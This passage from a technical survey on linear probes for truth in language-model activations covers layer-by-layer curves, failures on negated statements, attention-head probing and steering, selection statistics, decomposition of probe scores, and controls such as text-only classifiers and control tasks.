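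Researchers who only need a good detector don't have to choose a single layer. Guo and colleagues fitted a probe at every layer and averaged the scores. This beat the selected layer in all 18 combinations of model and dataset, by between 0.006 and 0.052 in AUROC, and learning a weight for each layer brought no further gain on average. Damirchi, Imezadelajara and colleagues (2026), in *Truth as a Trajectory*, classify the changes in activations from layer to layer, and report that this depends less on surface wording than conventional probing does. Neither method shows where in the model truth becomes readable, so studying that still requires the layer-by-layer curve.

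### Onset, peak and plateau

A typical curve stays near 0.5, rises to a peak or plateau, and sometimes falls again in the last layers. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) summarises such curves by their peak layer, their onset (the first layer where accuracy reaches 0.6), and the share of layers with accuracy of at least 0.6. These numbers are convenient, but none of them identifies the layer where the model stores a fact.

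The onset is the layer by which a linear probe can separate the classes at the probed token. The model may have recalled the fact earlier, at another token. The probe may also be separating the classes by something other than truth, especially in early layers, as the negation results below show.

True and false statements are easiest to tell apart at the peak layer. Vicidomini separated what attention and the feed-forward layer each add to the residual stream there, reading both at the full stop. In all 14 models, the attention output alone separated true from false better than the whole residual stream did. In Llama-3.2-3B, the attention output scored 0.887 and the residual stream 0.787. Since attention copies information from other positions, much of the signal at the peak probably came from elsewhere in the sentence.

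A probe's score may plateau simply because later layers don't remove the signal, since what one layer adds to the residual stream stays there until another cancels or obscures it. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes experiments in which the prompt stated the truth value. In the main comparisons, once a probe's score reached 1.000, it stayed there at every later layer measured, and the paper warns that such a probe may be reading a retained copy of the input. When the model had to infer the truth value, the same kind of probe scored at chance through layer 16.

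A late fall doesn't mean the model has lost the fact either. In Llama-3.2-1B, Vicidomini's score dropped from 0.691 to 0.551 over the three layers after the peak. When Vicidomini set the feed-forward outputs of those layers to zero, the score at the end was 0.744. Removing them also raised the score in the other eight models tested. Later feed-forward layers therefore seem to overwrite the truth signal at the last token, perhaps because the model is by then preparing to predict the next word.

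### Recalled facts, counting and arithmetic

The most informative sweep for factual statements is in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* by Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), who varied how much work it takes to tell whether a statement is true. All the factual tasks use the same knowledge of cities, so harder tasks don't require rarer facts.

| Task | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
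| F0 | One fact | The city of Boston is in the United States. |
| F1 | One fact and a negation | The city of Boston is not in Australia. |
| F2 | Two facts joined by "and" | It is the case both that the city of Lyon is in France and the city of Osaka is in Japan. |
| F3 | Counting over two cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Italy: Milan, Naples. |
| F4 | Counting over five cities | Exactly 3 of the following cities are in Spain: Madrid, Oslo, Seville, Lima, Valencia. |
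| F5 | Two counts over six cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Japan and 1 in Egypt: Osaka, Cairo, Lima, Kyoto, Oslo, Rome. |
| A1 | One operation | 37 + 15 = 52 |
| A2 | Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 |
| A3 | Three operations | (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13 |

Each task had between 1,000 and 2,000 examples, half of them false. False sums differed from the correct result by at most 10, so a rough estimate would rarely show that they were wrong. The models were instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2b and Gemma-2-9b. At every layer, Poulis and colleagues fitted a logistic regression probe to the residual stream at the last token, using 70% of the examples for training and 30% for testing.

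In Llama-3.1-8B, F0 to F3 became almost perfectly separable in the early to middle layers. F4, F5 and the arithmetic tasks became separable only in much later layers, and some of the harder tasks never fully did. At layer 12, where simple facts were already easy to classify, the probe for one-step sums still scored about 0.65. The F4 probe reached 0.82 at layer 25.

Although F3 is a counting task, the model can solve some examples by checking whether both cities are in the named country, much as in F2. To test whether counting itself was the obstacle, Poulis and colleagues tried lists of three and four cities. Performance fell at three cities and fell very little further at four. They acknowledge that harder statements are also longer, but if length alone were the cause, performance would decline more steadily.

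For F0 to F3, probes from early layers pointed in different directions, while those from later layers pointed in similar ones, with a sharp transition between them. A3, F4 and F5 showed no such transition. At layer 25, a probe trained on F3 scored only 0.57 on F4, although a probe trained on F4 did much better. The two tasks therefore do not share one usable direction at that layer.

The results fit well with the idea that recalled truth appears in early layers and computed truth in late ones, but Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the models could answer the questions. If Llama-3.1-8B cannot count cities in a single pass, a low score on F4 reflects that missing ability, and we can learn little from it about how the model represents truth. Vicidomini recommends testing what a model can do before studying its activations, which would be the natural next step here.

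### Why probes fail on negated statements

A probe can score near 1 on F0 without having found truth. In Llama-3.1-8B, Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on F0 at each layer and applied it to F1. By layer 8 the probe was nearly perfect on new F0 statements. But from layer 4 to layer 10, its AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, where guessing would give 0.5. The probe separated true from false almost perfectly but got nearly every label backwards. The problem disappeared in the middle layers.

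Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann had already found that Azaria and Mitchell's classifier failed on negated statements, and concluded that it had learned something that merely accompanied truth in its training data. Bürger and colleagues proposed an explanation based on two directions. They approximated the activation of a statement by

a = μ + τ t_G + τp t_P

where μ is the mean for the topic, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general direction t_G always points from false to true. The polarity-dependent direction t_P points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones.

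| Statement | Truth (τ) | Polarity (p) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | +1 | +1 | + t_G + t_P |
| Paris is in Japan. | −1 | +1 | − t_G − t_P |
| Paris is not in France. | −1 | −1 | − t_G + t_P |
| Paris is not in Japan. | +1 | −1 | + t_G − t_P |

Bürger and colleagues estimated the general and polarity-dependent directions by least squares at layer 12 of Llama 3 8B, then tested them on a topic they had left out. The general direction classified both affirmative and negated statements well. The polarity-dependent direction did well on affirmative statements but had almost zero accuracy on negated ones. The team found the same two-dimensional structure in Gemma-7B and Llama-2-13B, and considered it universal.

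The equation also shows when a probe should fail. Training on affirmative statements gives a mean difference along t_G + t_P, while true and false negated statements differ along t_G − t_P. The dot product of these two vectors is

(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = ‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²

If t_P is longer than t_G, the product is negative and the probe gets negated statements backwards. If the two are equally long, the probe performs at chance. If t_G is longer, the probe transfers correctly. Under the two-direction account, any of these outcomes can occur, depending on the relative lengths of the directions at that layer.

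Poulis and colleagues measured these relative sizes throughout Llama-3.1-8B, as shares of the truth-related variance:

| Layer | General direction | Polarity-dependent direction |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 0.09 | about 0.38 |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 |

By layer 16 the general direction had the larger share and the other was declining. Squared length corresponds roughly to variance, so the equation predicts that the probe will be inverted at layer 7, at chance at about layer 12 and successful in later layers. The probe's scores follow this pattern, even though it used logistic regression and the equation is exact only for mean differences. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two directions looked equally important to Bürger and colleagues because layer 12 is about where one overtakes the other. The variance ratio would not have revealed this, because on statements of one polarity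 both directions contribute to the separation it measures between true and false.

Early layers may represent whether the city and country match, with the model combining this with the negation only later. This is more plausible than Poulis and colleagues' description of the early probes as capturing "sentence polarity". Polarity cannot fully explain the results, because every F0 statement is affirmative and the probes still separate true ones from false ones. In the table of four statements, t_P also has a plus sign whenever the city and country belong together, whether or not the sentence contains "not". An early probe would then depend on the model's factual knowledge, or at least on learned associations between names, without detecting whether the sentence as a whole is true.

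The transition may come later in other models. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, Vicidomini trained a probe on affirmative statements at layer 14 of 28, and it did not transfer to negated statements. Its AUROC was 0.981 on affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones. A general direction at the same layer scored 0.954 on the negated statements.

This matters for an argument by Bao and colleagues, who attribute probes' failure on negated statements to the model's limited capability. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and counted any AUROC above 0.5 on the negated versions as success. The probes succeeded on no topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. But they tested each model at only one layer, which for Llama-3.1-8B was layer 12, in the middle of the transition. Weaker models may lack a consistent truth direction, or they may develop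 one at a later layer. A full sweep on negated statements would distinguish these possibilities, and adding one to any study takes almost no extra work.

### Asking the model to judge

The results so far come from statements presented on their own. Poulis and colleagues also placed "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it, then probed the final colon. Simple facts still became almost perfectly separable by the middle layers. For one- and two-step sums, scores rose gradually and peaked only in the last layers, instead of rising sharply at a particular layer. The F3 signal appeared later, and F4 and F5 reached lower scores than before.

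The instruction also changed the probes' directions. For F0 to F2, probes trained with and without it were nearly perpendicular, and a probe trained on bare statements lost much of its accuracy at some layers when applied to prompts with the instruction. Probes trained with differently worded instructions were closely aligned. In Llama-3.1-8B, asking for a judgement also helped probes transfer from arithmetic to facts. At layer 25, probes trained on two-step sums averaged 0.96 on F0 to F2 with instructions, but transferred weakly without them.

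One control prompt began with "Green table running bright." and another with "Read the following sentence.", and both ended in "Answer:". They changed the directions less and did not produce the same improvement in transfer. Keeping the question but removing "Answer:" left the directions close to those from bare statements. The effect therefore seems to need both the question and the cue to reply.

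The probe may be detecting the model's upcoming reply, already encoded in the activations at the final colon. This would explain the late peaks and the similarity between different instructions, but it remains untested because Poulis and colleagues did not examine the models' replies. If so, instructed prompts are poorly suited to locating factual knowledge, since the upcoming reply can be wrong even when the statement's truth can be decoded from the model's activations. In any case, two sweeps are comparable only if they use the same prompt.

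### Is there a typical depth?

Many sweeps peak near the middle. Vicidomini's 14 models, all with about three billion parameters or fewer, peaked between 36% and 63% of the way through, and 12 of them peaked between 46% and 59%. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports peaks in the middle layers for every model and dataset. In Llama-3.3-70B, the chosen layer is slightly earlier, at layer 33 of 80 (41%). Ying and colleagues found the same best layer in the base and chat versions of each model they tested.

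In other studies, probes did best at later layers. In Aiersilan's sweep, linear probe accuracy on the three natural-language datasets peaked at 41–56% of depth in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, but at 68–71% in Qwen2.5-7B. *DePass* (2025) reports that accuracy in several Llama and Qwen models improves with depth and often exceeds 90% in the middle-to-late layers.

Aiersilan used the same data and method for all three models, so the later peak in Qwen2.5-7B must come from the model or from noise. It doesn't seem to be a general property of Qwen models, since Vicidomini's five Qwen models, all smaller, peaked at 47–57% of depth. Guo and colleagues chose layer 19 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B (68%) on each of two datasets. In Llama-3.1-8B, they chose layer 21 of 32 (66%) on one dataset and layer 28 (88%) on the other, so the Qwen layer was about as deep as the Llama layer in one case and shallower in the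 other.

Some of the disagreement may come from nearly flat curves. When a curve barely changes from 40% to 90% of depth, one study can report a peak at half depth and another at three-quarters without the models differing in any important way. The kind of statement also matters, since counting and arithmetic become readable in later layers than simple facts in the same model. For short factual statements, the middle of the network is a sensible place to start, but no fixed percentage of depth can replace a sweep.

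## Probing single attention heads

A layer sweep locates the truth signal by depth, but each layer contains dozens of attention heads and a feed-forward network. To look inside a layer, researchers can either fit a separate probe to each head's output, or fit one probe to the residual stream and divide its score among the components whose outputs sum to the stream.

### What a head adds at one token

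In slightly different notation, *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) gives a head's weighted sum over the current and earlier tokens as

z = Σₛ αₛ V xₛ

where xₛ is the rescaled residual stream at token s, αₛ is the attention weight on that token, and V is a matrix that compresses the stream to the head's own size. The attention weights are positive and add up to 1. A second matrix, O, expands z again, and the head adds the result, Oz, to the stream. In LLaMA-7B, z has 128 coordinates and the stream has 4,096.

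Most head-level studies probe z. A probe on Oz with direction θ computes θ · Oz, which equals (Oᵀθ) · z, so it is also a linear probe on z. Expanding z to Oz therefore gives a linear probe no new information, and a probe on z has far fewer weights to fit.

### Li and colleagues' map of 1,024 heads

The best-known study of this kind is still Li and colleagues' 2023 study of LLaMA-7B, which has 32 layers of 32 heads. They turned TruthfulQA's 817 questions into 5,918 question-answer pairs, each labelled true or false, and recorded every head's output at the last token of each pair. They then trained one probe per head on 80% of the pairs and measured its accuracy on the rest.

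Many heads in every layer scored close to chance. A few scored much higher, mostly in the early to middle layers. The best was head 18 of layer 14, at 83.3%. A probe on the outputs of all 1,024 heads together reached 84.4%, so the best head alone was nearly as informative as all of them.

Li and colleagues used 50% as the score for guessing in their map. But the questions average 3.2 true answers and 4.1 false ones, so a probe that always answered "false" would score about 56%. They also appear to have split the data by question-answer pair rather than by question, so leakage may have raised the scores.

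For head 18 of layer 14, they trained a second probe whose direction had to be perpendicular to the first. It still beat chance, and they concluded that truth occupies a subspace rather than a single direction. But a perpendicular probe can beat chance even when true and false statements differ by a single shift, as in the two-dimensional example used earlier to compare probes. There, the best classifier points along (1, −0.8), which is not exactly the direction of the shift, so the perpendicular direction, (0.8, 1), still has an AUROC of about 0.75. The separate directions that Bürger and colleagues found for affirmative and negated statements are better evidence of a subspace.

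### Steering the chosen heads

Li and colleagues then used the map to change the model's answers. They ranked the heads by validation accuracy, kept the top 48, and shifted the output of each one at every token the model generated:

z → z + c σ θ

Here θ is the head's mean-difference direction, scaled to length 1. σ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along θ, and c sets the strength. The main score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so a model cannot score well by always replying "I have no comment". The table gives this score for LLaMA-7B, with c tuned separately for each row.

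| Heads shifted | Direction | Truthful × informative |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 30.5% |
| Top heads | Random | 31.2% |
| Top heads | Probe weights | 34.8% |
| Top heads | Mean difference | 42.3% |
| All heads | Mean difference | 35.4% |

The method raised the score of Alpaca, an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA, from 32.5% to 65.1%. The directions learned from TruthfulQA also improved LLaMA-7B's scores on three other question sets by 1.5 to 4.7 points. But in a comparison that used only 5% of the questions, steering scored 43.5%, lower than the 49.5% reached by putting example questions and answers in the prompt.

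The random directions had almost no effect, so the direction matters. The evidence that these particular heads matter is weaker. Shifting all the heads worked less well than shifting the top ones, but that may only be because disturbing fewer heads is better. Ruling this out would require a comparison with 48 randomly chosen heads, each shifted along its own mean difference, which is missing. A later section discusses what steering can show about whether a model uses a signal.

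### The best of a thousand useless heads

Choosing heads by their scores creates the same statistical problem as choosing layers, with far more candidates. Suppose a model has 1,024 heads, none of which carries any information about truth, and a researcher scores a probe for each on 200 validation statements, half of them true. Each probe guesses, so its accuracy varies around 50% with a standard deviation of

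√(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 3.5 percentage points

If the heads' errors are independent, the highest of 1,024 such scores will on average be about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, or about 61%. About three heads will reach 60%, and the best will reach 64% in one study out of twenty. The top 48 will average about 57%, but on new statements they will all fall back to 50%.

This cannot explain a score of 83.3% on nearly 1,200 validation pairs, so Li and colleagues' best head carries a signal. The heads at the bottom of their top 48 are less certain. Li and colleagues tuned the method using 5% of the questions for validation, which gives about 300 answers and a standard deviation of almost 3 points in a head's measured accuracy. A head near the cutoff could therefore easily enter or leave the top 48 by chance.

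Real heads are not independent, since all the heads in a layer read the same stream. Their scores rise and fall together, which usually makes the best score under pure guessing lower than 61%. The label-shuffling test that Vicidomini used for layers takes this into account. For heads, the researcher refits all the probes after each of B shuffles, records only the best validation score, and counts the shuffles whose best score is at least as high as the real one. The p-value of this permutation test is

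p = (1 + count) / (B + 1)

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-scan study that appeared to find activity in a dead fish, recommends this formula. With 100 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.0099, so a stricter threshold requires more shuffles. The paper also recommends comparing the trained network with randomly initialised copies, because random layers can preserve information from the input words. In its test on BERT, an older language model, probes for the sentiment of film reviews did better than chance at every layer, but their results did not differ significantly from those of probes on random copies at any layer.

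A permutation test on the best score shows that at least one head carries a signal. It doesn't show that the other 47 do, or that the top-scoring head is better than the second. To test either claim, the researcher must score the chosen heads on a separate test set. A head chosen in advance needs only about 57% accuracy on 200 new statements to beat guessing at the usual 5% significance level.

In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026), the researchers chose five of 144 heads on one part of their data and disabled them on another. Performance on a copying task fell by 0.412 nats (a unit of log-probability), compared with an average of 0.029 for randomly drawn heads, and none of 1,000 random draws matched the chosen five. But the extra damage to copying over arithmetic was within the range for random heads, so it remained uncertain whether the effect was specific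 to copying. *ObserverBench* (2026) reports a stricter procedure. The researchers ranked 784 heads by where they attended, disabled the top 32 one at a time on separate data, and kept eight. They then tested those eight on 256 new prompts against similar heads from the same layers.

The ranking can also fail when the task is too easy. In *RealControlBench*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied the selection method of Li and colleagues to instructions such as "answer in lowercase". They trained probes to distinguish prompts with the instruction from prompts without it. In Qwen3-8B, between 643 and 745 of the 1,152 heads scored 100% on the 40 validation examples, so the choice of which 48 to steer depended on how ties were broken. For an instruction to end with a fixed sentence, 650 heads scored 100%, yet steering the chosen ones never produced an acceptable answer. The probes may have detected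 only the wording of the instruction. Simple true and false statements could cause the same problem, and a larger validation set with harder examples would help separate the heads.

### Does it matter which heads one picks?

The choice of attention head probably matters very little for detecting falsehoods. In the layer-averaged detector of Guo and colleagues, choosing heads at random instead of using the best one in each layer lowered AUROC by only 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points across nine combinations of model and dataset. Even using the worst head in each layer lowered it by only 0.5 to 3.7 points.

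This seems to contradict the map from Li and colleagues, in which many heads are near chance. Averaging about 30 weak probes can produce a strong detector, which explains part of the discrepancy. But Guo and colleagues also compared single heads, and found that AUROC within a layer typically varied by only 5–7% of its mean. They computed those scores on the training data, where even a useless head tends to score above 0.5, and their statements came from a different dataset than Li and colleagues'. Measuring held-out AUROC for every head on both datasets would show how concentrated the signal is.

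Guo and colleagues also found that the outputs of probes in the same layer had an average correlation of 0.65 to 0.75, which they took as a sign of redundancy. But some correlation is inevitable because two accurate probes must agree on most statements, even if they use different information. Calculating the correlations separately for true and false statements would be more informative.

Other work suggests that the ranking is at least partly stable. Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Stays in the Family*, scored heads by how well a probe could detect whether an answer fitted a text or image given to the model. This measures faithfulness to a source rather than recall of facts. The heads' scores in a language model correlated at about 0.77 to 0.98 with those in versions of it trained to process images. When the two models were given different datasets, the correlations for the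 Vicuna family were still 0.51 to 0.64, which chance would not produce.

Between Vicuna-7B and the unrelated Mistral-7B, the correlation was only 0.04 to 0.08. Choi and colleagues conclude that such heads are specific to a family of models, but one would expect a low correlation anyway. Heads take on their roles during pretraining, and there is no reason to expect head 18 in one model to match head 18 in another. They also conclude that the best heads are in the middle to deep layers, because 16 of the top 20 in one model were in layers 10–31. But those layers contain 69% of the model's heads, so about 14 of the top 20 would be there by chance.

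A head may also score high without being specific to truth. *Balancing Stylization and Truth via Disentangled Representation Steering* (2025) ranked heads by how well they separated true from false answers, then by how well they separated writing styles. The two sets of top heads overlapped. Ranking the heads on an unrelated distinction is a useful check, since heads at the top of both lists may just be informative about many things.

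### Splitting one probe's score

The alternative to a thousand probes is to fit one and trace its score back to the components. Because the residual stream is a sum, the probe's score is the sum of its values for the parts:

θ · x(ℓ) + b = θ · x(0) + Σ θ · (head outputs) + Σ θ · (feed-forward outputs) + b

The sums run over every head and feed-forward layer up to layer ℓ, at the probed token. For layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, there are 480 heads, 15 feed-forward layers and the starting vector, so the score has 496 parts plus the constant.

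In this example, the stream has two coordinates, the model has two heads and one feed-forward layer, and the probe has θ = (2, −1) and b = −4.5. The table shows what each component adds at the full stop of a true statement and of a false one.

| Component | Output (true) | Output (false) | θ · output (true) | θ · output (false) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting vector | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
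| Head A | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Head B | (3, 1) | (3, 1) | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Feed-forward | (−1, 1) | (−0.5, 1) | −3 | −2 | −1 |
| Total | (4, 3) | (3.5, 3) | 5 | 4 | 1 |

After adding b, the scores are 0.5 and −0.5, so the probe classifies both statements correctly. Head B contributes most to each score but nothing to the difference between them. Head A separates the statements, and the feed-forward layer cancels half of its effect. A real study should compare components by their average contribution for true statements minus their average for false ones. These differences add up exactly to the gap between the two classes' average scores.

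AUROC doesn't divide up in this way, because a component with no average difference can still improve the probe by cancelling noise from another.

*Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same arithmetic for a probe that predicts how two entities are related, multiplying each feature by its probe weight and adding up the products for each head.

### The complication of layer normalisation

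The sum is exact if the probe reads the raw residual stream. Many probes instead read the stream after layer normalisation, which rescales each vector before a component uses it. In its simplest form, layer normalisation divides the vector by its root mean square, which depends on every component.

In the example, the stream for the true statement is (4, 3), with a root mean square of 3.54. Leaving out b, the score after rescaling is 5/3.54 = 1.41. If we hold the divisor fixed, head A's share is 2/3.54 = 0.57. But removing head A leaves (3, 3), whose root mean square is 3, so the new score is 3/3 = 1. The score falls by only 0.41, so holding the divisor fixed overstates head A's effect by more than a third.

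Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured this error for the score that GPT-2 Small gives the correct next word. They compared each head's share of the score under a fixed divisor with the change in the score after subtracting that head's output from the final stream. The average error was 49% of the average effect. The error was zero in a version of the model that they had retrained to work without normalisation. They studied the model's output, not a truth probe, but the calculation is the same. Fitting the probe on the raw stream is therefore simplest. Standardising each coordinate with a fixed mean and standard deviation from the training data causes no problem, because θ and b can absorb these numbers.

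Some models also normalise each component's output before adding it to the residual stream. Vicidomini found that in Gemma-2, outputs recorded before this step did not add up to the total, with a typical error of 94%. Recording them after it reduced the error to less than one part in ten million. Every study of this kind should check that the recorded outputs add up to the total.

Even an exact sum counts only what a component adds directly at the probed token. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) points out that this omits later changes to a head's output. Later heads can amplify or cancel it, and later feed-forward layers can make it point in the probe's direction when it did not before. An early head may therefore be essential even if its direct contribution is zero.

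Several methods try to include these indirect routes. *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) multiplies each component's output by the gradient of the probe's score, which estimates how a small change in that output would affect the score through all later layers. The results no longer add up to the score, because the method can count a signal at the head that produced it and again at each component that passes it on. *DePass* carries the separate parts forward through the model and projects each onto the chosen direction. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) replaces the feed-forward layers with a simpler model made of sparse features, then traces the paths from these features to the probe's score.

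### Attention against feed-forward layers in fourteen models

Vicidomini compared components in 14 small models from six families, the broadest such comparison so far, but treated all the heads in a layer as one unit. At the peak layer, the attention output separated true from false better than the whole residual stream did. With a separate direction fitted to each component, attention also beat the feed-forward output in all 14 models, for example with an AUROC of 0.845 against 0.734 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The lead was at least 0.03, the minimum Vicidomini had set for counting a difference as real, in ten of the 14.

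A second measurement used one direction for both components, fitted to the residual stream at the end of the peak layer. For each component, Vicidomini subtracted the average projection for false statements from the average for true ones and divided the difference by the spread within the classes. In 13 models, the feed-forward layer pushed towards the true side at the peak and towards the false side one layer later. Its value fell from +0.49 to −1.26 in Llama-3.2-3B, but only from +0.11 to −0.15 in the larger of the two Granite models. The exception was Phi-2, which runs attention and the feed-forward layer in parallel and had a negative value in both layers.

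Vicidomini's own control shows that the reversal just after the peak depends on where the direction is fitted, not on anything special about that layer. In most of the models, refitting the direction at an earlier or later layer moved the reversal to the layer after that one. The stream at the end of a layer includes that layer's feed-forward output, so a direction fitted there is biased towards that output. When Vicidomini fitted the direction just before the feed-forward layer added its output, the positive feed-forward value disappeared. At the peak of Llama-3.2-3B, the feed-forward value was then −1.43 and the attention value +1.63.

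The attention value in that comparison has the same flaw, because the stream at that point already includes the attention output. Applying a direction to later layers gives the cleanest evidence, because their outputs weren't used to fit it. In those layers, attention mostly pushed the same way as the existing direction and the feed-forward networks pushed against it, at least in the models that don't share Granite's design of sending each token to a few of many feed-forward networks.

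The opposition has only a small effect on readability. Removing the part of a feed-forward output that lay along the truth direction raised AUROC in 17 of 18 tests, but by an average of 0.014. In three models, removing the rest of the output at the layer of the reversal lowered AUROC at later layers by 0.021 to 0.033. Later layers therefore seem to use some of what the feed-forward layers add, so the feed-forward layers do not simply erase information about truth.

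### Carrying truth without computing it

A high probe score shows that a head's output differs between true and false statements, but the head may only have copied that difference from elsewhere. Suppose an earlier feed-forward layer has already marked the word "France" with +1 because the statement is true, or "Japan" with −1 because it is false. If a later head at the full stop gives that word an attention weight of 0.9, it will output +0.9 or −0.9. A probe on this head will separate true from false statements perfectly, even though an earlier component compared the city and country at a different token.

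The formula for z shows that a head is a linear map if its attention weights are the same for every statement. Such a head can move a linear truth signal but cannot create one, because any difference between its average outputs for true and false statements must already exist as a difference between its average inputs.

To see whether the weights matter, one can compare a true and a false statement with the same number of tokens and split the difference between the head's outputs:

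z(true) − z(false) = Σₛ Δαₛ V x̄ₛ + Σₛ ᾱₛ V Δxₛ

Δ is the value for the true statement minus the value for the false one, and a bar marks the average of the two. The first sum comes from changes in where the head attends, and the second from changes in what it reads. In "The city of Paris is in France." and "The city of Paris is in Japan.", the residual stream is identical before the country's name, so only the country and the full stop contribute to the second sum. Averaging over a balanced set of statements removes the effect of the particular countries.

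If the second sum accounts for most of the gap, the head mainly carries information already present at the tokens it reads from, and the next step is to probe those tokens just before the head's layer. A large first sum is harder to interpret, because the head may be comparing the city with the country, or an earlier component may have made the comparison and changed where the head attends. Geva and colleagues also found some heads whose weights linked a subject to its attribute, so heads can hold factual knowledge of their own.

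## Ruling out signals that only accompany truth

Careful dataset preparation removes the cues a researcher anticipated, but others usually remain. A probe that scores well at some layer or attention head may be detecting one of these cues instead of truth. The table lists common ones, with a control for each.

| What the probe may read | How it comes to match truth | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Right answers contain "no" and "not" more often | A classifier trained only on the text |
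| Length | Whoever wrote the wrong answers made them longer | A classifier trained only on length |
| Likelihood | True sentences are more common in ordinary text | Statements that are likely but false |
| Topic | More of the statements on some topics are true | Labels shuffled within each topic |
| Compliance | Every training prompt calls for a truthful answer | Prompts that call for a false answer |
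| Dataset identity | True and false statements come from different sources | Labels shuffled within each source |

### A classifier that sees only the text

The most useful control never touches the model's activations.

1. Describe each statement by its surface: counts of words, pairs of words and short strings of letters, along with its length and topic.
2. Train a simple classifier on this description, using the same training examples and labels as the probe.
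3. Score it on the probe's test examples.

Only the amount by which a probe beats this score is evidence about the model. The classifier should not be a pretrained language model, which might recognise true statements using facts learned in pretraining. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* also requires a probe to beat the accuracy of always guessing the more common label.

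In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) computed floors for Marks and Tegmark's datasets. The text classifier got 46% right on city statements, which is close to guessing and suggests that the balancing worked. It got 99% right on "larger than" statements and 97% on "smaller than" statements. For a statement like "Sixty-one is larger than fifty-two", a classifier can learn one weight for each number in first place and another for each number in second place, then add the two weights to predict whether the statement is true. A high probe score on these two datasets therefore shows little about the model.

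Wording is a weaker explanation when a probe works on a dataset it wasn't trained on. A text classifier trained on both "larger than" and "smaller than" statements had an accuracy of 0.49 on Spanish translations, while Marks and Tegmark's probes reached 0.97 in both Llama-2-13B and Llama-2-70B. But when trained on "larger than" statements alone, the text classifier got every "smaller than" statement wrong, and the probe's accuracy was only 0.07 in Llama-2-13B and 0.55 in Llama-2-70B. The probe in Llama-2-13B was apparently tracking whether the first number was larger.

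Answers to questions are harder to balance than templates. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) described each answer in TruthfulQA by six numbers covering negation, hedging, length and vocabulary. Logistic regression on these numbers, without the question, separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.715. On the question-answering part of HaluEval it reached 0.973, largely because the wrong answers averaged 11.2 words and the right ones 2.3. The AUROC of 0.943 that Lee and colleagues reported for supplied TruthfulQA answers is well above the 0.715 baseline, but a probe with the same score on those HaluEval answers would do worse than the regression.

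Namjoo and colleagues also cleaned TruthfulQA. They repeatedly removed the pair of answers that most reinforced the pattern and refitted the classifier, then restored any pairs they could without exceeding their limit. This left 476 of 790 pairs, with an AUROC of 0.528. They cleaned for only the six features, so a richer text classifier might still find cues in the remaining pairs.

### When a score of 0.95 means little

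Suppose that a probe gets 95% of 200 test statements right and a text-only classifier gets 93%. Garg measures how much of the available room above the floor a probe has covered:

share of headroom = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling is the best score obtainable from the full input. It is usually unknown for factual statements, so Garg sets it to 1. Here the probe covers (0.95 − 0.93) / (1 − 0.93), or about 0.29, of the gap between the floor and the ceiling. With a floor of 0.50, the same probe would have covered 0.90 of the gap.

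The two-point difference is also only four statements, since the probe got 190 right and the text classifier got 186. The evidence for the probe is strongest if it got everything right that the text classifier did, plus four more statements. Even then, if the two were equally good, all four disagreements would favor the same one with probability 2 × (1/2)⁴, or one in eight. Any further disagreements would make the evidence weaker. We can therefore conclude almost nothing from this result about what the model represents.

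It doesn't show that the probe reads wording either, since two classifiers can get the same statements right by different means. To tell which the probe reads, the researcher can look at the statements that the text classifier gets wrong. A probe that uses the same cues will get them wrong too, while a probe that reads truth should do about as well on them as elsewhere. This example has only 14 such statements, so the researcher would need to write more.

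A text-only classifier can score close to an activation probe. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) describes probes for sycophantic responses, which tell users what they want to hear. For Gemma-3-12B, a text-only classifier had an AUROC of 0.97 on factual questions and 0.91 on matters of opinion, within 0.01 to 0.03 of the activation probe. The paper acknowledges that the Gemma probe may rely partly on surface features.

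### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe may also succeed by memorising its training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, originally for probes that identify parts of speech.

1. Give every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, and keep it the same wherever the word appears.
2. Train a probe of the same design on these random labels. Grammar doesn't help here, so the probe has to memorise words.
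3. Subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

On ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5, so its accuracy on the real task was much weaker evidence about ELMo. The linear probe was slightly more accurate at the first layer than at the second, but less selective (26.0 versus 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes individual words easier to recognise.

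*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random labels comes from the probe alone. The paper's method scored 74.5% on a control task, which would have made it the least selective method tested. However, the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite.

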